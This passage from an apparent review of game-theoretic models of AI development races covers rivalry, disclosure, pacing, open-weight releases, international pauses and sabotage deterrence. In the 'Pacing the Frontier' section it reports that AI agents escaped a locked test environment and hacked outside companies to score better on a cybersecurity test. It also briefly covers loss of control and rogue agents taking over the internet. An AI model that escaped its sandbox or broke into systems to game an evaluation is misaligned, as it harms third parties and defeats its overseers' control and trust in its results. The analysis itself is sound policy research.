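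These cases show that beliefs about a rival affect speed, but they provide little evidence about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose them to fit the model. Their account of the atomic bomb has a similar weakness. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the American project became more secretive and took more risks. They attribute the change to rising decisiveness, but the United States also entered the war during those years, which must have raised enmity.

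They concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, so their model does not establish whether openness would make today's AI race safer. But it does show a problem with verification. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory is keeping an agreement may also learn how far ahead it is, and if its lead is small, that knowledge could make both sides hurry. A check that proved compliance without revealing capability would avoid this. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust that agreements need. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in work by Fudenberg and Koh, where rivals choose their speed over time, hidden capabilities can also make slowing down harder to sustain.

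### When a developer chooses what to reveal

Both models fix what each side knows, but real developers often decide what to disclose. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that has found firm evidence of a dangerous capability and can either warn the public or stay silent. A warning helps defenders fix the weakness, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. A rival that sees a chance to catch up may then start its next training run early. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

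Anthropic gave a warning of this kind in April 2026, when it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic also started a project to help defenders repair them. Competitors could see from the announcement how capable the model was. OpenAI expanded its programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work soon afterwards, but Ding cautions that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule.

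Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident on balance if a lower risk is the laboratory's only reward for giving them. Preparing a warning takes resources and may shrink the laboratory's lead, so the laboratory gives one only if the resulting repairs reduce the danger by more than the rival's haste increases it. A subsidy can remove this safeguard, because the laboratory might then issue a warning for the money even if the rival's haste added more danger than the repairs removed.

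### Changing the model's assumptions

In the Armstrong model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than a rival's win, which seems wrong if the disaster could kill everyone. At any lower enmity, the disaster is worse. Roussel and colleagues instead represent the harm from a disaster with a separate number, *C*, alongside the winner's advantage, *W*. This is equivalent to an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*) on the Armstrong scale. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good, enmity is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe a team that preferred a disaster to a rival's win.

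Assuming a single winner probably exaggerates the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), the first company to release a product gains a larger share of the market but leaves some for its rival. A smaller difference between winning and losing means lower enmity and therefore more safety.

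Companies could also reduce that difference on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Suppose that enmity is 1, the companies promise half the prize, and each values donated money as highly as its own profit. Enmity then falls to 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The difficulty is making the winner pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

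The race may also continue after one state has won, in which case the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this lowers safety further, because each state's precautions still slow it down just as much but now prevent only part of the danger. If both states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1 and neither knows its capability, each may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. However, a follower doesn't always add to the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

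Developers can also change their approach to safety with each new model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. Choi and colleagues give companies two chances to release a product and find that competition can make them too slow as well as too fast. If the companies' systems are similar and their own tests are unreliable, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This result depends on companies being able to withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm. They cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and they might be unable to withdraw an AI that has escaped human control.

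Safety can make a product more useful, although the assumption that it always slows developers down has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter replied that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to work well in the real world. For example, a bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent sometimes sends money to strangers. RAND argues more broadly that AI's value depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents and misuse, and it counts managing large-scale risks as one of five contests between nations.

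The Armstrong model can accommodate this reply. If greater usefulness makes up for half of the speed that a team loses through its precautions, each unit of safety lowers the team's score by only half a unit, and a lead of 0.2 allows twice as much safety as before. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, the risk of disaster then falls from 2/3 to 5/12, the same improvement as doubling µ. If usefulness made up for all the lost speed, the teams would have no reason to skimp on safety.

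How much this helps depends on who would suffer the harm. Customers pay for an AI that doesn't delete their files because they would bear the loss. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon, so a developer that skips those tests may lose no sales.

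## How shared danger and the number of rivals set the speed

A company that finishes a powerful model early keeps the whole advantage, while its rivals and the public share the added danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much faster this makes rivals go than they would if they set the pace together. Gan considers three AI companies in one country, so a single government could bind them all with a common rule. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

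### Why a racing company accepts so little delay

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Every company also devotes a fixed 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control over an AI, wipes out all three companies, whichever one caused it.

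Running a powerful model adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety research gradually reduces both. Delaying the stronger model therefore gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to existing models.

Gan adds up the monthly chances of catastrophe to get a "cumulative hazard", *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a 1 percent monthly chance for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. *V* is the amount by which one more month of delay cuts *H*. In the main scenario, *V* shrinks as the companies slow down, because by then safety research has removed much of the danger.

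Suppose that a common rule sets one research share for all the companies, so as to maximise their combined value. Another month of delay postpones their profits, which costs them a fraction *r* of that value. Nobody falls behind, because everyone arrives a month later. The rule should therefore accept the month if

*V* ≥ *r*.

A company that delays alone gets a worse bargain. With *N* companies, its AI accounts for only 1/*N* of the total danger, so its delay cuts *H* by *V*/*N*. Its rivals enjoy the same cut without paying for it. The company loses *r* from the postponement, and it also becomes less likely to win the market. This second loss depends on two numbers. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by *e*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the prize for leading the market makes up a share *p* of the industry's final value. If the companies were level, falling a month behind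 costs one of them *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N* of its value. It accepts the delay only if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*, which simplifies to *V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, *k* at 0.075 and *p* at one half. With these values, a month's delay lowers a company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its value by 2.5 percent. Adding *r* and multiplying by three gives 8.3 percent. A racing company therefore rejects a month's delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by less than 8.3 percentage points, while the common rule would accept a cut of 0.25 percentage points.

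### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table compares the race with the common rule. The two middle rows each remove one cause of the haste.

| Who sets the pace | Smallest *V* that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing companies that count all the danger they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
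| Separate companies with no reward for being early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from the model's formula for arrival dates. The research share is more than 800 times smaller under the common rule, but the takeoff period lasts only about four times as long. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount of computing. If a government accepted at most a year's delay, the best common rule would give a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

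The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of *k* that produces this share. The model therefore calculates how much slower companies would jointly choose to go if they raced this fast, but doesn't test whether they do.

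The answer depends heavily on whether safety research teaches the companies anything. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow them down. The rule also serves the companies, not the public. Counting harm to outsiders would justify more caution, but counting customers' benefits from better AI would justify less.

The share of the haste attributed to the contest for the market, rather than to the externality, depends on which is removed first. Ending the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the companies already count all the danger they add, ending the contest cuts the probability only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The two causes reinforce each other because a company that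 counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning.

At a lower level of danger, the externality matters more. If a full-speed race carried a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, ending the contest would close 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, the externality and the cost of postponing profits would be enough to push companies past the assumed speed, so the contest would explain none of the gap. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates were not specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but they suggest the 91 percent is at the upper end of a wide range.

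### One careful company, or audits for all

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule.

If one company shows a little restraint, its rivals might not slow down. Gan finds that they slow down if the prize is large and speed up if it is small. With three companies, the dividing line is a prize worth three times what each company would have without it. The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives a more hopeful result, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work. In that model, a company that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

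In Gan's model, companies would not keep a joint promise to hold to the common rule's pace, because each would gain by going faster. But they choose their pace only once, so they cannot respond when a rival breaks the promise, as companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can.

Safety audits alone do not slow the race either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. To estimate how much such audits could achieve, Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The companies respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, which shortens the takeoff period to about 16 months. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. An auditor with the power to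 hold back a dangerous model would limit speed directly, but Gan's analysis does not include one.

### A rival in another country

A common rule at home could let a foreign developer overtake domestic ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind the leader. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, and this learning closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap shrinks, so it takes more than six months to catch up.

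Let *u* be the follower's progress from learning from the leader divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, it needs (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead to catch up. When *u* is 3.9, this is about twice the lead, so a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. Gan took both durations from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the follower's dependence on the leader. In the full model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning, but nobody has measured this share directly.

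Under the first model's common rule, which sets a research share of 0.06 percent, the follower overtakes after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until it finishes, the leading country must allow its companies a research share of at least 0.85 percent. With safety research still at 5 percent, the share that best balances danger against delay is 2.5 percent. That share gives a 57 percent probability of catastrophe worldwide, compared with 80 percent if both countries race. More than half of the 57 percent comes from the follower's AI.

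Some domestic safety rules raise the danger worldwide. If one ignores the follower, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But with the follower included, the ceiling raises the worldwide probability of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up.

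A pause by both countries avoids this problem. If both stop capability research for 24 months but continue safety research, the probability falls to 7 percent. This assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, for instance by using its own AI for defence. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the probability with the same pause is 79 percent. The result therefore depends more on this assumption than on the pause.

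The pause also becomes harder to police over time. Because computing power keeps growing, a follower that secretly resumed its research would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. In Gan's example, each country values the pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the leader has at least a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time, since its expected value is then at most 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. As the time to discover cheating shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause.

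The example reaches this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose the values for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts. A follower that broke the pause at the start would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would still finish first after resuming on schedule. The follower therefore gains from cheating only under the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example in a military crisis.

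### More developers in the race

In Gan's model of one country, each additional company speeds up the race until the companies can go no faster. This is because each company then takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it adds and faces one more rival that might win the prize.

| Companies | Smallest *V* that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
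|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, the companies may slow down as their number grows. But the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

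In Gan's model, newcomers bring their own computing power, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues they take a share of the industry's fixed resources. If there are more than a critical number of companies in the second model, they keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who developed that model, told UChicago Harris that a company races "because other firms are racing" and a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it raced.

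Suppose that a safe win is worth 30 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −100, and the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent. Even if the company were certain to win the race, its expected value would be 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 100 = −22, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if two rivals will build it regardless, the company's expected value is −40 if it stays out and 0.6 × 10 − 40 = −34 if it joins with a one-in-three chance of winning. It therefore joins, unless its entry would raise the probability of catastrophe by more than about 5 percentage points. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that bound everyone would let them avoid a race they would prefer not to have.

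Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of companies. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies can do more safety work as well as move faster, so restricting their computing power could make AGI less safe. Mergers would lower the danger in Gan's model, though it leaves out the higher prices that customers might pay when fewer companies compete.

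### Publishing every discovery

More developers need not mean a faster race if none of them can get ahead. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. All the companies then work from the same knowledge and reach each new capability together, so there is no reward for being first.

Publication also removes the externality. When companies keep their findings to themselves, a company that slows down reduces only the danger from its own AI. If they share everything, each company's research advances every company's AI, so a company that slows the common pace by a month cuts the whole industry's hazard by *V* and gives up *r*. Its condition for slowing down is then the same as under the common rule, *V* ≥ *r*, and the industry settles at the rule's pace without a limit on research. But a company that kept a discovery secret would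 regain a head start, so somebody would have to enforce publication.

Real open-weight releases are much less complete. The leading developers mostly keep their best models closed, and some developers release the weights of only some of their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, listed Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as an open-weight model in May 2026, but Alibaba offered its larger Qwen3-Max only as a paid service. Publishing a model's parameters also doesn't reveal everything its developer learned while training it, so the developer can keep an advantage in building the next model.

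Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. These figures measure how quickly other developers catch up, not how soon the leaders publish. A leader that publishes nothing can keep its whole head start, so there is still a reward for speed.

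Partial openness could even strengthen the incentive to hurry. Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike. In their model, companies can still gain by releasing first, whereas nobody can under Gan's ideal open source. An open-weight release makes rivals' technologies more alike but keeps the reward for releasing first.

Releasing a model's weights also lets new competitors build on it. Most people who download the model lack the computing power to train a frontier model, but they can still add to the danger. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between frontier and open-weight models as time for defenders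 to prepare. AISI estimates that the lag in cyber capabilities was previously six to ten months and is now four to seven, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which makes it harder for a leading country to slow down alone. In Gan's model of two countries, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the leader's longest safe pause from 12 to 15.2 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe after that pause from 29 to 18 percent. Freer publication would shorten the pause and raise that probability. A country could try to let its companies share findings with each other but not with foreigners, but this would not work for models that anyone can download.

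## When rivals would hold back by choice

Companies in Gan's model cannot respond when a rival breaks a joint promise to slow down, but real companies can. If the threat of a renewed race keeps each of them to a slower pace, a race is not inevitable even without an enforcer.

### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic added that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped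 a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. The software developer Simon Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

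Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, in which he argued that companies had to pace the development of their models and warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis had all backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

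The companies had agreed on very little in practice. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that they had not settled what "paced" means. It could mean limiting what models can do, computing power, or the share of resources that goes into new systems. The companies also need a way to check compliance. Amodei suggested "embedded evaluators", independent experts with access to a company's internal models and records. Governments would have to cooperate too, since antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might stand in the way. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering".

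David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to get rules that serve itself. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, agree that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. But a refusal would not show that the appeal was insincere, because in a trust dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still refuse to do it alone.

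Sacks and others also objected that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly conceded this, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could then give up its lead, match China's research speed with a fraction of its computers and use the rest for safety. OpenAI had also lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time. The argument is weaker if export controls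 fail or China can steal or copy American models, and Parrack takes both dangers seriously.

Amodei published a second essay late in the year. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its proposals for legislation include evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also announced some voluntary steps.

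### When pacing pays more than racing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, analyzes when companies that care only about profit would limit their own speed without a government requiring it. In the model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety, which includes technical research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

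A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *b*. If both companies race, their profits therefore grow at the rate *a* − *b*. If both move at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*). The companies discount future profits at a rate *r*, and a profit of 1 that grows at a rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) in total. Suppose that they start level with each other and with safety. If both keep pace with safety, each gets

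1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

If both race, each gets

1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*),

where *h* is the "effective hazard". The real danger may rise as capability pulls away from safety, and *h* is the constant danger that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*) ≤ *r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*, which simplifies to *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

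The right-hand side is the growth that both companies give up by moving at speed *g* instead of 1. Joint pacing is worthwhile when the danger they avoid is at least as large as that lost growth.

For example, let *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The lost growth is 0.5. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each company gets 1/2.5 = 0.400 from joint pacing and 1/2.9 = 0.345 from a joint race. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model's unit of time is not a month or a year.

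### Why a joint gain is not enough

Both companies in the example prefer joint pacing, but each might do better still by racing while the other holds back. Suppose that each picks one speed and keeps it forever, and that the danger above the safety level is a constant 0.9. The model's assumptions then give a company these payoffs:

| | Rival keeps pace with safety | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps pace with safety** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
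| **Company races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a company raises the growth of its own profits by (1 − *g*)*a*, or 1, which outweighs the danger of 0.9. If the rival races too, its extra speed takes away (1 − *g*)*b*, or 0.5, and the danger outweighs the remaining 0.5. A company that holds back while its rival races doesn't become safer, because the danger depends only on the more capable company.

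Companies that can react to each other may escape the dilemma. If one speeds up and the other follows at once, the first gets 0.345 instead of the 0.417 it would get by speeding up alone. It has no reason to speed up, because it was getting 0.400 by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a harsher threat also works, in which any breach leads to racing forever.

But the ability to react doesn't end a race if each company expects the other to race whatever happens. In one example, with the same effective hazard of 0.9, the leader is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. It gets a payoff of 0.340 if it waits for the rival to catch up and then races again, and 0.345 if it races immediately. Pacing and racing are both equilibria here, and which one the companies reach depends on what they expect of each other.

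The possible outcomes depend on the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Below the lower limit, either company can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing, which is more than it would get from pacing. Above the upper limit, a company that is level with safety and ahead of its rival gains by holding back for a while, even if the rival never slows down, because the short period of safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead it loses.

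Companies in the model count only their own lost profits, so they could race at a level of danger that the public would never accept. Even cooperation between them may not be safe, because for some values in the middle range, both can earn more by taking turns pushing capability beyond safety than by pacing.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper limit from 1 to 0.2, so pacing becomes the only equilibrium at a constant danger of 0.9. However, if the danger starts at zero and grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

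Whether the leader holds back also depends on the starting point. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because a pause would leave it exposed to the danger from existing models for a long time while its profits did not grow. Anyone who thinks AI capability is already that far ahead should therefore expect less from voluntary pacing.

The model has only two companies, and both know exactly what level is safe. Real developers disagree about that level, so a pace that one company considers careful may look like a breach to another. They also have more than one rival. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses to join, "we still face almost as much risk", which fits the model's assumption that the most capable system determines the level of danger.

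### Progress hidden inside companies

A company can respond to a rival's breach only after discovering it. The leading developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breach months late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version with a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A company that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds, and the rival can then match its speed but can't close the gap.

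In the example with a constant danger of 0.9, secret racing is worth 0.395 if the lag is 0.5 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it can last with the shorter lag but not the longer one. The limit is a lag of about 0.61. A company that races in secret for that long gains a lead of about 0.3, which keeps its profits roughly 36 percent higher than if its rival were level. When the effective hazard is at or above the upper limit, pacing can last with any lag, because even a permanent lead isn't worth the danger.

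Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, as a possible evaluator. A company might welcome this scrutiny, because rivals have less reason to race if they can see it holding back.

The Armstrong model led to the opposite worry, that a team with a small lead cuts its precautions once it can see how close its rival is. The conclusions differ because teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so a team can use what it learns to take more risk and its rivals can't respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team can learn of a rival's breach in time to respond. If AI began to improve itself so fast that a few weeks' lead decided the race, a response would come too late, and the Armstrong worry would apply again.

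### When a state would pause

States might also hold back out of self-interest. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Four quantities shape the decision:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
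- The cost of losing control, *C*, measures the damage from a catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much luck there is. When it is low, even a small advantage in capability almost guarantees victory.

In this model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent risk of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses and wins has no such risk. A paused state can still win, so "pausing" here means developing superintelligence slowly and safely rather than banning it permanently.

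Let *q* be the 15 percent risk and *f* a state's chance of losing if both pause. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *Wf*(1 − *e*<sup>−*q*/*σ*</sup>)/*q* − 1.

If its rival races, the state does better by pausing when

*C* ≥ (1 − *q*)*Wf*(*e*<sup>*q*/*σ*</sup> − 1)/*q* − 1.

Suppose that the winner takes everything and that *σ* is 0.1. If the states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. It resists this temptation if *C* is at least 1.6. It pauses even against a racing rival if *C* is at least 8.9. These limits are different when one state leads, because the leader has less to gain from speed and the laggard has more. The formulas give four kinds of outcome, shown here for two level states and for a leader that is 0.2 ahead:

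| Cost of losing control | States are level | One state is 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race ("Preemption") | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") |
| 6 | Both race or both pause | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Subversion is the most surprising outcome, because opponents of a pause usually assume that a leader must race if its rival does. With a *C* of 3, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent if it pauses while the laggard races. The leader still prefers to pause, because the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 percent. Its expected payoff is 0.45, compared with 0.30 if it races too. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

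A treaty that made the laggard pause would raise the leader's payoff from 0.45 to 0.88. The laggard's payoff would fall from 0.15 to 0.12, so it would want something in return for signing. The leader could share some of its gain, for instance by promising access to the finished technology, and still be much better off than without the treaty.

As in the Armstrong model, a smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, level states can sustain a joint pause when *C* is at least 0.8, half the previous minimum. Doubling *σ* has almost the same effect.

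### The 15 percent risk and the perceived cost

The fixed risk of 15 percent is open to doubt. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers. The median forecast of the chance of human extinction in these surveys is often around 5 percent, but 38 to 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Fifteen percent lies within this range, but the model depends on how much riskier it is to race than to pause, which the surveys don't measure.

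The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If a racing state kept the same advantage in speed but ran only a 5 percent risk, two evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause only if *C* were at least 6.8, instead of 1.6. Someone who thinks a loss of control could end in extinction may put *C* far above both numbers, which makes the exact risk less important. If someone expects a severe but limited disaster, the exact risk could determine whether they conclude that the states could sustain a pause.

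Governments also act on how dangerous they think AI is, whether or not they are right. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger is growing, and cite open letters by researchers, the Bletchley summit, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity. Much of this evidence comes from people who do not decide national policy, and the polling covered only Americans. The reactions of Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry in September 2026 suggest that concern had not risen nearly as much among those in power. However, Singer thinks Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

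Even a government that fears a loss of control has to guess whether its rival fears it too. If neither state is ahead and *C* is 3, a state that expects its rival to dismiss the danger will race. The model uses the same *C* for both states, and Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to future work.

### Trust or sabotage

Katzke and Futerman make a qualitative case for restraint. They argue that the decisive military advantage that could justify a race to superintelligence would also make the race more dangerous. A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy would have a strong motive to attack before the project succeeded, and haste would make losing control of the AI more likely. They conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint and would hold back if each trusted the other to do the same.

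The main objection is that both governments would have to accept the whole argument. A government might believe in the decisive advantage but expect to control its AI and to finish before anyone could attack. It would then prefer to race even if its rival held back, and assurances from the rival would not change its mind.

Fear could restrain rivals that do not trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. A state could disrupt its rival's project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, destroy its data centres. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the AI Futures Project has outlined a similar way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In Fudenberg and Koh's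 model, such a threat would make racing more dangerous, so it could support restraint even if the risk of accidents were too low to do so alone.

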